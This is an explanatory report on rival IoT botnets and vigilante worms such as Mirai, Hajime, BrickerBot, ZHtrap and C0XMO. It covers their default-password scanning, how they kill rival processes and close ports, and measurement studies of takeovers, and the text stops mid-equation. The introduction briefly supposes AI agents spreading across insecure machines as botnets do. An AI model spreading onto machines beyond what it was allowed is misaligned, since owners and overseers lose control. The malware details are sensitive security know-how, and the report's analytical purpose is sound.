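# Rival botnets, vigilante worms and device-destroying malware: competition for insecure machines and what it implies for AI agents

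## Insecure devices and the malware that lives on them

A botnet is a group of internet-connected machines, called bots, that one operator controls through malicious software running without the owners' knowledge. For years most bots were desktop PCs, but since 2016 many of the largest botnets have consisted of home routers, security cameras and the recorders that store the cameras' footage. These devices are small, cheap computers that stay on all day, though few people think of them as computers.

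Several operators usually target the same devices at once, and each wants sole control of them. Their malware therefore removes any rival malware it finds and often blocks the route it used to get in. A few malware authors have used similar techniques and said they were protecting the internet. Hajime, a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) that researchers discovered in October 2016, blocked ports that the Mirai botnet used to get in. BrickerBot, which appeared soon afterwards, destroyed insecure devices so that nobody could add them to a botnet.

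This history raises two questions. The first is whether competition between botnets limits the total number of infected machines or only moves machines from one botnet to another. The second is whether people who enter others' machines without permission to defend them improve the situation. The answers would also matter for AI agents if they ever spread across badly secured machines as botnets do, and someone then proposed releasing software to remove them.

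### Why the devices stay open

A device on the internet has an address, and that address has about 65,000 numbered ports, which sort incoming connections by the program meant to receive them. Web pages usually travel over ports 80 and 443. Port 23 is conventionally used for Telnet, an old, unencrypted way to log in to a remote machine and type commands, though some devices use 2323 instead. Port 22 is for SSH, the encrypted successor to Telnet. A port is open if a program on the device answers there. If nothing answers, or a firewall drops the connection first, an intruder cannot log in through that port, even if the password is weak.

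Many cameras and routers do answer, and their password is the one set at the factory. Manufacturers often give a whole product line the same login. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) matches the passwords in Mirai's code, which anyone can look up, to the products they open: "vizxv" for a Dahua camera, "00000000" for a Panasonic printer, and "xc3511" for a type of Chinese video recorder.

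Some owners can't change the passwords on their devices. Flashpoint, a security company that examined the devices behind some of the 2016 attacks, found that a large share contained products from the Chinese supplier XiongMai Technologies. The maker had written the Telnet password into the firmware, the permanent software on the device, and provided no tool for changing it. The device's settings page has no record of the Telnet account, so setting a strong password there leaves the Telnet login unchanged. Radware's *The deplorable state of IoT security* explains that owners couldn't easily switch Telnet off either, because a start-up script turns it on at every boot. Flashpoint put the number of susceptible devices on public addresses at over 500,000.

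Other weaknesses are built into the firmware. A chip maker supplies ready-made software with its chips, a device maker builds on it, and often neither takes responsibility for updating it. The finished firmware ships as a single digitally signed file, so the owner cannot replace a faulty part and has to wait for the manufacturer to issue a new version, which never happens for a discontinued product. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a 2026 report by Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, gives the example of Boa, a small web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. More than 500,000 machines were still running it in July 2026. Censys also found 117,000 login pages for one kind of fibre router open to the public internet, although these pages are meant for first-time setup and should not be reachable afterwards. A reachable page does not prove that the default password still works, so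 117,000 is better treated as an upper limit on how many of the routers it found still accept that password.

It is also hard to warn the owners. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that nothing public shows who owns a camera, and that its maker usually has no way to contact that person. The camera still works, so the owner has little reason to suspect a problem.

### How Mirai spreads

Mirai came out of a protection racket. Paras Jha and Josiah White ran ProTraf Solutions, which sold Minecraft server operators protection against floods of hostile traffic. According to Censys, ProTraf also generated the floods. Jha and White brought in Dalton Norman to help with the botnet behind the scheme, and the three had built Mirai by the summer of 2016.

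The released source code shows how an infection happens. A bot picks internet addresses at random, skipping those on a built-in exclusion list, and sends each one a small packet requesting a connection on port 23 or 2323. It keeps no record of the addresses it has tried and does not wait for replies, so even a low-powered device can scan quickly. When a machine responds, the bot tries to log in over Telnet with ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a list of 62. If one works, the bot sends the address and the working pair to a report server.

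After the bot reports a device, a separate program called the loader installs the malware. The loader logs in with the same username and password, checks the device's processor type and downloads the matching version. Once running, the new copy deletes its own file, hides under a random process name and kills any competing malware. While it waits for attack orders from the operator's command-and-control server, it too scans random addresses.

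These crude methods worked very well. Antonakakis and colleagues tracked Mirai's spread through a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses where any arriving traffic is suspect. The first scan came from one rented server in the early hours of 1 August 2016. When the botnet itself appeared a few hours later, 834 devices were scanning within a minute and 11,000 within ten. After 20 hours, Mirai had about 64,500 devices. Its early doubling time of about 75 minutes was slow compared with the earlier worms Code Red (37 minutes) and Blaster (nine minutes). Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that weak hardware, the low success rate of its login guesses or a bottleneck at the loader may have slowed Mirai.

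### What a reboot does and doesn't do

Mirai deletes its file after starting, so the only copy on the device is in working memory, which is cleared when the power goes off. Switching an infected camera off and on again therefore removes the malware.

Rebooting removes the malware only temporarily, because the password hasn't changed. Experts told the journalist Brian Krebs that a vulnerable device could be reinfected within minutes of a reboot (Krebs on Security, 2016). CISA's *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*, a US government alert from October 2016, therefore advises disconnecting the device, rebooting it, and then changing the password before reconnecting it.

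The telescope data allow a rough check. The telescope received 116.2 billion Mirai probes in about seven months, or about one per address every twelve minutes. If Mirai picks its ten guesses evenly from the 62 pairs, about one visit in six includes the right one. A freshly rebooted camera would then last a little over an hour on average against Mirai alone, and less in busy weeks or when other malware was trying the same passwords. "Minutes" may therefore describe the bad case rather than the average.

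A reboot also opens the device to competing botnets. The malware that was on it has no advantage over the others, and the next to guess the password gets the machine. Some later malware survives reboots. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) reports that FlyLegit, a botnet active since late 2025, does this by writing itself into the scripts that a device runs at start-up. It too kills competing processes, to keep the device's resources for itself.

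### What a bot is worth

These devices are mainly used for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of machines, each contributing very little, send traffic to one target until its connection or servers can no longer cope. The French hosting company OVH measured a Mirai attack at about one terabit per second from 145,000 devices. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* repeats these figures from OVH's own reports. That is roughly seven megabits per second per device, enough to fill many home connections. An operator who shares a camera with a rival also shares its connection, and can't count on having all of its bandwidth for an attack that a customer has paid for.

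Bursztein, who co-wrote the 2017 study, concluded from the wide variety of targets that booter services, which sell attacks on demand, ran at least some of the largest Mirai botnets. The operator of one Mirai variant admitted in court that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to knock out its competitors. A decade later the business is much bigger. In the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), prosecutors describe four botnets, with more than three million infected devices between them, whose operators sold access to other criminals. Some of the attacks reached about 30 terabits per second.

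Flooding is only one way to make money from a bot. Jha and Norman later built a second botnet of over 100,000 devices, mostly in the United States, and used it mainly for advertising fraud, using hijacked routers to imitate people clicking on ads. The U.S. Justice Department described the scheme in *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* (December 2017).

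Sole possession is also a defense, because any rival that gets onto the device will probably try to kill the malware already there.

### A limited supply that keeps refilling

The host pool of a piece of malware is all the machines it can infect. Its size depends on the malware as much as on the machines, since a different password list or a new software flaw opens a different set of devices. Bashlite, an older family that also guessed passwords, used six usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai's list included most of those and added logins for particular cameras and routers, so the two pools overlapped heavily. Dale Drew, then chief security officer of the network company Level 3, told Krebs on Security that the two in many cases targeted "the same devices".

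The pool of insecure devices is finite at any moment, and Mirai seems to have reached its limit quickly. After the first weeks of growth, the number of infected devices settled at 200,000 to 300,000. Then, in late November 2016, one operator added an attack on port 7547, which internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. The attack reached devices that password guessing had not, and infections briefly hit 600,000. It also crashed routers at Deutsche Telekom, cutting off about 900,000 customers. The company patched its routers soon afterwards, which Antonakakis and colleagues think best explains the subsequent fall in infections.

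By the end of February 2017, Mirai was down to about 100,000 devices. The losses varied widely between networks. Telefónica Colombia, which had been the most infected network in the world, lost 38,589 bots, or 98.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues take such drops as a sign that certain network operators intervened. Anyone who credits a rival botnet or a vigilante worm with Mirai's decline has to account for that possibility first.

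New devices add to the supply of insecure machines. In 2016 the research firm Gartner expected people to connect 5.5 million new things to the internet every day. Most would have been no use to Mirai, but even a tiny insecure fraction would replace many cleaned or discarded cameras over a year. So a botnet can grow by taking machines from a rival or by being first to reach one that is new or has just rebooted. How much the fighting between botnets matters depends a good deal on which of these supplies most of the bots.

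The pool can also grow suddenly, as it did with port 7547. It grew again in late 2025, when the operators of the Kimwolf botnet found a way to reach devices on home networks that outsiders normally can't contact. After a security firm made the method public in January 2026, other operators copied it and were soon "competing for the same pool of vulnerable devices" (Krebs on Security, 2026).

### A short chronology

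Jha published Mirai's source code under the name Anna-senpai, saying in an accompanying message that he had made his money and that too many people were now looking at these devices. Since then, anyone with modest skill has been able to run a version of Mirai, and much of the malware described below derives from the released code.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2016 | Mirai begins to spread. |
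| 30 September 2016 | Jha posts the source code on Hackforums, a hacking forum. |
| October 2016 | Researchers discover Hajime. On 21 October a Mirai botnet floods Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and users lose access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. |
| Late November 2016 | Mirai infections peak at about 600,000. |
| Late 2016 to December 2017 | BrickerBot destroys insecure devices. |
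| December 2017 | Jha, White and Norman plead guilty. |
| Late 2024 | Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, appears. By mid-2025 it is behind record-breaking attacks. |
| October 2025 | Operators use Aisuru to launch Kimwolf. |
| 19 March 2026 | Authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany move against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. |

Mirai is still in circulation. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mirai made up 92.9% of the distinct malware files that the security company Zscaler saw aimed at its customers' devices from September 2025 through August 2026. This share is a poor guide to how many machines each file infected, because Mirai's source code is public and every operator can compile a slightly different version. The targets have hardly changed. Routers and cameras drew more than 93% of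 the attacks aimed at a specific kind of device, and the oldest flaw that attackers were still trying to exploit was a 13-year-old one in Linksys routers.

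## How malware removes rivals and closes the way in

Malware that gets onto a camera or router competes with rival programs already running there and with whichever botnet guesses the password next. Many botnets have routines for dealing with both. The practice is common enough that MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues intruders' techniques, added an entry for it, *Exclusive Control*, to its ATT&CK catalogue in January 2025. The entry covers Linux, Windows and macOS, and its examples include disabling a vulnerable service, repairing a flaw, deleting other malware and stripping accounts of their privileges.

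Analysts know these routines mainly from examining malware code. When someone has released the source code, as Jha did with Mirai's, analysts can read it. Otherwise they capture a copy of the malware, often with a honeypot (a decoy machine that records attacks), and reconstruct its instructions from the compiled program.

### Occupying the login port

The crudest way to lock out rivals is to remove the login service. Normally only one program at a time can listen on a given port. Mirai ends whatever program is listening on port 23, which is Telnet on most of its targets, and then occupies the port itself. A rival that connects gets no login prompt, so it cannot try its passwords. Sinanovic and Mrdovic (2017) describe a "killer" module that does this, running as a separate process alongside the scanning and attack modules.

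Antonakakis and colleagues report that Mirai also ends programs on port 22, the SSH port. *Worm War*, a 2020 study by Hilt, Mercês and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, reproduces a criminal forum post that adds port 80, used for web pages. Operators compile their own versions of Mirai, so both accounts may be right. Antonakakis and colleagues tried to identify infected devices from the pages and prompts the devices show to visitors, but many stopped showing them once Mirai had closed these services.

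Occupying one port doesn't close the others. Mirai left the encrypted web (HTTPS) and file transfer (FTP) services running, so an attacker who knew of a flaw in either could still exploit it. Mirai at first targeted only Telnet, but by the end of February 2017 its variants were also targeting 11 other protocols, and each addition made blocking Telnet a slightly weaker defense.

The block also lasts only while the bot is running, so a reboot reopens the port. Mirai is therefore designed to make reboots less frequent. Many small devices have a watchdog, a timer that restarts them if their software stops responding, and Sinanovic and Mrdovic found that Mirai switches it off.

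### The port that Mirai leaves open

Mirai's released code tries passwords on ports 23 and 2323, sending nine probes in ten to port 23 and the tenth to port 2323. Its removal routine frees and occupies port 23 but not port 2323.

Suppose two cameras have the same factory password. The first offers Telnet on port 23. Mirai logs in, ends the Telnet service and occupies the port, so the next botnet finds no login there. The second camera offers Telnet on port 2323. Mirai logs in through 2323 but occupies port 23, first ending any program that is using it, though probably none is. Telnet on 2323 keeps running and still accepts the factory password, so a rival can get in the same way Mirai did.

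A Mirai bot would soon log in to the second camera. At the scanning rates of 2016 and 2017, this would take a little over an hour on average for an unprotected camera. If only a tenth of the probes go to port 2323, the wait there is about ten times as long, or roughly twelve hours. The estimate includes all Mirai botnets, even the one already on the camera, but no other malware.

In a takeover, the newcomer's removal routine recognises the malware already on the camera and ends it, leaving the newcomer in control. If the routine doesn't recognise that malware, both programs keep running. This is co-infection, and researchers have since measured how common it is. Some developers of later variants noticed the mistake and corrected it, but many others copied the released code with the mistake still in it.

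### Searching for known rivals

To remove malware already on the device, which closing a port does not do, Mirai searches the running programs for signs of particular competitors. Antonakakis and colleagues name the malware known as .anime, the Qbot family and other versions of Mirai as targets. In the source code that Hilt and colleagues reprint, the .anime check simply looks for that text among the running programs and forces any match to stop. Anyone who compiles a new version can change the text, so operators can easily add one another's botnets as targets.

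A list like this catches only programs its author has heard of. A rival can escape by changing its name, and Mirai already hides under a random one. A malware author can respond by making the list longer. Hilt and colleagues found 438 program names in samples of Momentum, a botnet that Trend Micro described in December 2019. The names show which competitors the author knew about or had copied from someone else's list, but they are little evidence of how many Momentum met on real devices.

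Malware can also look for program names that seem random. Antiy's *Analysis of Mirai Botnet Variant “Aquabot”* describes a version of Mirai that ends any program whose name has at least six characters, including at least two digits. This can catch malware that is not on any list. If names were random strings of twelve lower-case letters and digits, the test would catch about nine in ten of them. It would miss a rival with an ordinary-looking name, and it would end a legitimate program that fit the pattern.

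A single search on arrival misses rivals that arrive later, so some malware keeps searching. *Mirai-like ELF Reversing, Part I*, by the independent researcher taogoldi, describes a sample from early 2026 that repeats an endless loop in which it disables download tools, ends competing programs and pauses. Disabling the tools takes them away from the owner as well as from rivals. An intruder who logs in usually needs one to fetch the malware, so a rival with the right password may still be unable to install anything unless it brings its own means of copying files.

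### Three families with the same habit

Hilt and colleagues trace most botnets of this kind to the freely available source code of three programs, Mirai, Qbot and Kaiten. Qbot, also called Bashlite, is Mirai's predecessor. Kaiten, also called Tsunami, takes its name and apparently much of its code from an earlier trojan, and Kaiten's source has been public since 2001.

| Family | How operators send commands | Removal of rivals | Rental price, March 2020 |
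|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | A protocol of its own | In the original code | $5–15 a month |
| Kaiten | Internet Relay Chat, an old system of chat rooms | In recent variants | $15 a month |
| Qbot | A direct connection to a server written into the code | In recent variants | $5–15 a month |

The three differ in how operators control them, but by 2020 versions of all three could remove competing malware. Mirai had this feature from the start, while Hilt and colleagues found it only in more recent versions of the other two. Their developers may have copied a successful rival, or added a defense because Mirai kept removing their bots, but the comparison can't show which. It also isn't reliable evidence of which family came first, because Hilt and colleagues date Qbot to 2008 by citing an article about an unrelated banking trojan with the same name.

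Malware sellers had also begun to advertise rival removal. One forum seller offered a version of Kaiten with a "pretty good botkiller", and packages that combined a private botnet, its servers, a password guesser and a bot killer could cost more than $150. Mirai's source code was free, and by 2020 Kaiten's was too, so a beginner could start with a removal routine that someone else had written. The advertisements are good evidence that customers wanted the feature, but the only evidence that it worked is the seller's word.

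### ZHtrap's approved list and decoys

ZHtrap, a descendant of Mirai that appeared in February 2021, keeps a short list of processes that may run and ends nearly all others, rather than keeping a list of rivals to end. Alex Turing, a malware analyst at Netlab, the network security division of the Chinese company Qihoo 360, reverse-engineered it and describes the method in APNIC's *ZHtrap botnet uses honeypot to harvest infected devices* (2021).

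The approved list consists of four system directories where a device normally keeps its own programs. ZHtrap checks every program that started more than 100 seconds after the device began to boot, and ends those running from anywhere else, whatever their names. It then records the remaining programs, compares each new one with that record, and ends it if it doesn't qualify.

Malware could apparently get round this method by putting its file in one of the four directories, which would get it past the initial check. It could also start within the first 100 seconds, as it might if it has written itself into the start-up scripts, because ZHtrap doesn't examine programs that old. Turing found that the method also stops many management tools from working properly, so an administrator who notices a problem may not be able to investigate it.

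ZHtrap also introduced a way to find devices that other botnets had already infected. It opens 23 ports on an infected device and records the address of any machine that connects to one of them. Its scanner then tries to break into that machine. ZHtrap uses a honeypot, normally a researcher's tool, to choose targets. The scanner also checks whether a target is a real device or a honeypot, presumably to avoid attacking honeypots.

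The method works because bots reveal their own addresses when they scan for new victims. Mirai and its relatives probe random addresses, so their bots eventually connect to ZHtrap's decoy ports, and each connection gives ZHtrap the address of a device that is probably infected. Finding the same bots by random search takes far more probes. When Mirai had 200,000 to 300,000 devices, out of about 4.3 billion possible addresses, a random probe would have reached one of them once in every 14,000 to 21,000 attempts.

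Collecting a device's address did not guarantee that ZHtrap could capture it. The first botnet may have closed the entrance behind it, and a camera with a weak password need not have any of the four software flaws that ZHtrap exploited. Some of the addresses will also belong to research scanners rather than bots. Cimpanu therefore goes a little too far in *ZHtrap botnet deploys honeypots to trap and steal bots from rivals* by writing that rival bots are by definition unpatched and still open to attack. Turing more cautiously explains that a device one botnet has infected must have some weakness, so it is worth another look. The code confirms that the decoy passes addresses to the scanner. Turing infers from this design that the malware's author meant to take bots from rivals, and it is hard to think of a better reason for it. Neither Cimpanu nor Turing reports how many devices ZHtrap took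 this way.

### C0XMO and malware that survives a reboot

Mirai's rivals in 2016 ran mostly in memory, so ending the program was usually enough to remove them. Malware that restarts itself is harder to remove. C0XMO, a new variant of Gafgyt (another name for Qbot), shows what a removal routine looked like by 2026. FortiGuard Labs, the research arm of the security company Fortinet, discovered C0XMO attacking a Japanese technology company that March. ASCII.jp's *DD-WRTルーターの脆弱性を悪用 新型ボットネット「C0XMO」の感染手口とは* (2026) contains an edited Japanese version of FortiGuard's analysis.

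C0XMO spreads through a flaw in older versions of DD-WRT, replacement firmware that some people install on their routers. To stay on a device, it first copies itself into several hidden files, schedules a task to run it every 15 minutes, and adds itself to the scripts that run when a user logs in. It can also restart itself if something ends its process, so a rival that only stopped the running program would not get rid of it for long.

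C0XMO then looks for rivals. It records its own process number and file name so that it won't delete itself, and compares every running program with a list of names. FortiGuard sorts these names into four groups: botnet malware, network services, programming tools, and tools that security testers use to imitate attackers. C0XMO stops any program that matches and, if the program's file is in a location on a second list, deletes the file too. Finally, it tries to remove the scheduled tasks, start-up scripts and system services that a rival could use to return.

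This goes well beyond ending a process, and it could remove malware that would survive both Mirai's routine and a reboot. But it still depends on lists, so it may miss an unfamiliar rival in an unfamiliar place. None of these steps repairs the DD-WRT flaw, so another attacker can get in the same way whenever the faulty service is running.

C0XMO's scanner treats other infected machines differently from ZHtrap's. It skips addresses on a list that includes honeypots, research institutions and known bots, as well as targets where it has already failed. It is unclear whether "known bots" means C0XMO's own, other people's or both. In the configuration FortiGuard recorded, the scanner tries 15 ports but not 2323, so it would miss the login that Mirai leaves open. FortiGuard found versions of C0XMO for several types of processor but based its analysis on the version for ordinary 64-bit PCs and servers,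 so some details may differ on a router.

### Intruders who repair the flaw

The most thorough way for intruders to keep rivals out is to fix the flaw they used to get in. Johns, Brook and Edmonds, of the security company Red Canary, describe intruders who did this on Linux servers in the cloud. The servers ran Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs, in a version with a critical flaw that let outsiders run commands. Red Canary saw the intruders exploring dozens of vulnerable machines.

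After getting full access to a server, the intruders downloaded two ActiveMQ files and replaced the faulty ones with them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker “Patches” Vulnerability Post Exploitation to Lock Out Competition*, this amounted to a legitimate repair of the flaw. The intruders could still get back in because they had already set up other ways to return.

A repair like this has advantages over ending programs. The corrected files remain after a reboot, and the server can keep running, so nobody notices a missing service. The intruders also don't need to identify their rivals, because the fix stops anyone who relies on that flaw. It doesn't stop someone who has a password or knows of a different flaw, and it doesn't remove intruders who got in earlier.

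The repair also misleads the owner. Companies use scanners to check their software for known flaws, and this server would now pass. Red Canary thinks that was part of the purpose. A second, clumsier intruder might also have set off an alarm and led the defenders to the first. An owner who finds that a flaw has been fixed without explanation should therefore want to know who fixed it.

Cameras and routers are harder to repair in this way, because an intruder can't easily replace one part of a signed firmware file. That may be one reason malware for such devices usually ends programs and blocks ports, which it can do from memory.

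### Motives and success rates

It is hard to tell from malware's code why it removes rivals or closes the way in. Hilt and colleagues argue that botnet owners evict each other because they don't want to share a router's bandwidth, since nothing technical prevents two pieces of malware from running on one device. This is plausible for botnets that sell floods of traffic. But the MITRE entry lists other reasons for taking the same steps. An intruder may fear eviction by a rival, or want less suspicious activity on the machine. Red Canary also offers two motives for the ActiveMQ repair, and the replaced files are consistent with either. Hajime, the worm that claimed to protect its hosts, blocked some of the ports that Mirai used, and an analyst who had only those instructions could not have known whether it was protecting the device or competing for it.

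The released code has no step to close port 2323, but it doesn't show whether the developers forgot that step or left it out on purpose. They more likely forgot it, since the open port helped rivals and gave the Mirai operators little that they didn't already have.

Success is even harder to judge from code. The analysis published by taogoldi, for example, relies on reading the program's instructions rather than watching it run. Reading can establish that a routine exists and what it would do if everything went as planned. On a real device, the malware may lack the privileges to end another program, the rival may restart before the next search, or the device may crash. Often the device will have no rival malware on it.

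Antonakakis and colleagues gathered 1,028 distinct Mirai samples and extracted 48 different password lists from those built for the three most common types of processor. These lists are good evidence of how much the variants differed in the devices they could enter. But the number of samples doesn't show how widely each one spread, since one may have run on ten devices and another on 50,000. To learn how often one botnet displaces another, researchers have to follow individual devices over time and identify the malware on each.

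## Measurements of botnets competing for the same devices

Researchers observing an infected camera remotely can see only its internet address and its traffic, which carries no serial number. They therefore have to infer which botnet controls the device from indirect signs, and their results depend a good deal on which signs they choose.

### Mirai and its first competitors

Antonakakis and colleagues recognised Mirai by a shortcut in its scanner. A connection request normally carries a random sequence number, but Mirai puts the address it is probing in that field. Other traffic would match this pattern by chance about once in 4.3 billion packets, so only about 86 of the 116.2 billion probes they counted as Mirai's were probably accidental matches.

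The matching packets came from 55.4 million addresses, although Mirai never held more than about 600,000 devices at once. Some of the difference comes from devices joining and leaving the botnet, but much of it comes from internet providers repeatedly giving customers new addresses. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore counted only the addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour, and treated a scan as over after 20 minutes without packets. Their peak of 600,000 and their later figure of 100,000 are both hourly counts.

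Every version of Mirai built from the released code has the same fingerprint, so the telescope could not show whose bots were scanning. To tell the operators apart, Antonakakis and colleagues extracted the names of control servers from malware samples and linked names that had shared an address. This gave 33 groups of servers, with no infrastructure shared between groups. A bot must look up its server's name before connecting, so they counted the lookups for each group at one large American internet provider.

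The original botnet dominated the lookups in late September and early October 2016, then gave way to two newer groups in mid-October. The newer group that attacked Dyn reached 61,440 lookups on its busiest day, against 58,335 for the original botnet and 36,378 for the other newer group. These numbers are only a rough guide to size because they come from an American provider, which sees few of the infections in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. Those countries had more than 40% of Mirai's infections.

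Adding features to the malware did not reliably make a botnet larger. One operator kept adding passwords but ranked only 19th of the 33 groups by lookups. The group that attacked Dyn ranked first, although its samples showed no such development.

Operators also used their bots to attack one another's servers. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of 484 control-server addresses. Flooding a rival's server can stop its bots from receiving orders, but the malware and any lockout remain on the devices.

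All this is good evidence that several operators were active and hostile to each other, but it doesn't show that they took devices from one another. Lookups of a botnet's server names can fall because a rival took its bots, because owners rebooted the infected devices, or because the operator switched to new names.

### How to date an infection

In *Examining Mirai's Battle over the Internet of Things*, Griffioen and Doerr (2020) found a way to track individual infections. They collected data from January to March 2018 with a network telescope of about 65,000 addresses. For six weeks of that period, they also ran 7,500 honeypots on home, cloud and company networks.

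The honeypots recorded 300 million login attempts, and a name in the malware's commands showed which variant was behind each one. When Mirai guesses a password, it also sends a command to run a program called MIRAI. No such program exists, so the device returns an error message, which confirms that the login worked. Operators who adapted the code usually replaced MIRAI with a name of their own, such as MIORI, JOSHO or MASUTA.

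The dates came from the telescope and a mistake in Mirai's code. Mirai chooses its targets with a random number generator, a formula that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. When Mirai starts, it makes its seed from the time in seconds, its own process number, the process number of the program that launched it, and the processor time it has used so far.

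These four values could in theory have supplied 94 bits of unpredictability, which is far too much to search. In practice they supply about 32:

- The time contributes about 16 bits, assuming that the program started within 24 hours of its first recorded packet.
- Mirai combines the two process numbers into a single value of 15 bits.
- The processor-time counter has barely started, so on many devices it has only two possible values, which is one bit.

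That leaves about 4.3 billion possible seeds, few enough for a computer to search. Each copy of Mirai also generates two random header values when it starts and puts them in every packet it sends. Griffioen and Doerr searched for seeds that would produce those two values. When several seeds matched, they ran each sequence forward until it produced an address in the telescope, then checked whether the bot had probed that address. The right seed contains the start time, so it dates the infection to the second.

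The end of an infection is harder to establish. Griffioen and Doerr treated a device as clean once its probes stopped for longer than expected by chance, but a reboot, a repair or a change of address can each cause such a gap.

Traffic records from a large network operator contained only 2.9% more addresses guessing Telnet passwords than the honeypots had recorded on the same day, so the honeypots recorded nearly all the Telnet guessing. Of the addresses behind it, 87% had Mirai's fingerprint. The honeypots did not cover malware that broke into devices by other means.

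### Most devices went back to the same malware

Griffioen and Doerr found 39 variants on 203,920 addresses. MIORI was the largest, with 75,249 addresses, followed by versions still using the name MIRAI, with 62,235. Only ten variants appeared on more than 2,000 addresses each.

About 27,000 infections began each day and nearly as many ended. Routers stayed infected for about 12 hours on average, so if other devices were similar, only about 14,000 devices were infected at any one time. Griffioen and Doerr describe the total of 203,920 for the whole study as similar to the 200,000 to 300,000 bots of 2016, but the 2016 figure was a count of devices infected at the same time.

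In 88.5% of new infections, malware had exploited the device before. This suggests that by early 2018, botnet operators were mostly recovering or taking known devices rather than finding new ones.

About 175,000 devices only ever had one variant during the study, while 28,000 passed from one variant to another at least once, so botnets took over about 14% of devices from one another. The 88.5% figure is much higher because it includes reinfections by the same variant, which were the majority. If the remaining 11.5% were first infections, the average device was infected nearly nine times.

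Takeovers usually followed a reboot, but some happened without one on devices that offered Telnet on port 2323, which Mirai leaves open. Cleaned devices were reinfected after 1 day and 9 hours on average. This is much longer than the hour or so that telescope data suggest for 2016 and 2017, when more bots were scanning. A minority of very long gaps also pulls the average up, as the standard deviation was more than four days.

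When the same variant returned, it did so after only 1.5 hours on average. The operator already has the device's address and password, because the bots report them, and can try them again. Griffioen and Doerr suspect that some operators noticed when a bot went silent and immediately reinfected the device, although they could not prove this from outside. Malware that crashed and restarted by itself might look much the same, since it would get a new seed.

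The names also complicate the takeover count. Several groups of servers were installing malware under the name MIRAI, so some of the "returns" were probably takeovers by another operator who had never changed the name. A device's move from XWIFZ to AKUMA, on the other hand, may not have been a takeover, because the two shared many of the servers that installed their malware, which suggests a common operator or at least some cooperation.

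### Co-infection

Griffioen and Doerr found two or more variants running at the same time on 8.9% of infected devices. Two devices sharing one address could look like a single device running both variants, so they checked whether both variants stopped sending packets together, as they would if a single device rebooted. A power cut could also stop two separate devices together, but probably not often enough to explain the whole figure.

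Some variants were much better than others at keeping a device to themselves:

| Variant | Addresses infected | Devices shared with another variant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIORI | 75,249 | 5,680 | 7.5% |
| JOSHO | 23,487 | 3,726 | 15.9% |
| MASUTA | 5,338 | 0 | 0% |
| SORA | 4,631 | 0 | 0% |

At the overall rate of 8.9%, MASUTA and SORA would each have shared more than 400 devices with rivals, so chance can't explain why they shared none. Griffioen and Doerr attribute this to better lockout, and several malware authors had corrected the port 2323 mistake. But the two variants may also have infected different kinds of device. If few of MASUTA's recorders offered Telnet on port 2323, rivals would have struggled to get into them regardless of what MASUTA did.

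Griffioen and Doerr illustrate co-infection with a device running XWIFZ and AKUMA. It shows that two variants can run together on one device, but because these two shared servers, it is a poor example of rivals failing to remove each other.

### Why larger botnets recover devices sooner

A botnet with more bots sends more probes, so it should usually be the first to reach a device that has just rebooted. Suppose one botnet has 20,000 bots, another has 2,000, and both have the device's password. If all the bots scan at the same speed, the larger botnet will reach the device first about ten times in eleven.

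Griffioen and Doerr found that larger botnets tended to be quicker to claim a device that another variant had just lost, with a correlation of −0.501 between size and the time taken. They write that size therefore explains half of the difference between variants, but the usual measure is the square of the correlation, which gives about a quarter. Size is an advantage, but most of the variation comes from other factors.

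Some malware may run badly on some devices. In one Turkish network, MIORI lasted 106 minutes on average before the device rebooted, and MASUTA only 32. Hajime's infections there lasted nine times as long as the network's average. The reboots happened at different times and the devices were later infected again, so a power failure or an organised cleanup is unlikely to have caused them. Griffioen and Doerr suspect that some malware was crashing the devices. The comparison supports this but doesn't prove it, because Hajime may have infected different device models from MIORI and MASUTA.

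A botnet that keeps crashing its devices gives rivals repeated chances to infect them, so its operator might gain more from stable code than from a better list of competitors to remove.

### A password nobody else is trying

A small botnet can avoid competing with larger ones by finding devices that they cannot enter. MASUTA did this with one login, the username "root" and the password "00000", which worked on an old model of video recorder. After its operator added the login, MASUTA gained 2,645 devices in Vietnam in one day, growing from 810 to 3,455.

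AKUMA's list included 17 logins that no other variant used, and its infections were concentrated in Japan. Regional patterns like these arise because telephone companies give many customers the same router, so a password for that router can be very useful in one country and almost useless elsewhere.

Each bot makes only a limited number of guesses, so operators also gain by dropping passwords that rarely work in a particular network. Griffioen and Doerr observed that MIORI, MIRAI and JOSHO bots in different networks used different password lists. A botnet that specialises in this way misses some devices in other networks.

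An operator cannot rely on keeping a new password secret for long, because every guess reveals it to whoever is watching. Griffioen and Doerr tracked new logins as they spread between variants. Smaller botnets were more likely to copy logins, while the two largest mostly used ones they had introduced themselves. Large botnets borrowed only from other large ones. Cult, for example, took most of its borrowed logins from JOSHO.

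So a new password gives a botnet a set of devices to itself until other operators notice and copy the password. Botnets then compete for those devices again, and the larger ones regain their advantage.

### What a reproduction number of 1.0033 means

Griffioen and Doerr also used a measure from epidemiology, the basic reproduction number. They estimated it at 1.0033, which they described as barely enough for Mirai to sustain itself. In their abstract, they go further and call these botnets "not self-sustaining", arguing that the botnets would die out if operators stopped restarting them.

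A basic reproduction number, written R₀, is the number of new infections that one infected device causes when every other device in the host pool is still free. A reproduction number below 1 means that the infection shrinks. For an established botnet, though, part of the pool is already infected, and a bot that finds one of those devices gains nothing. If *i* is the infected share of the pool, each bot causes this many new infections:

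R = R₀ × (1 − *i*)

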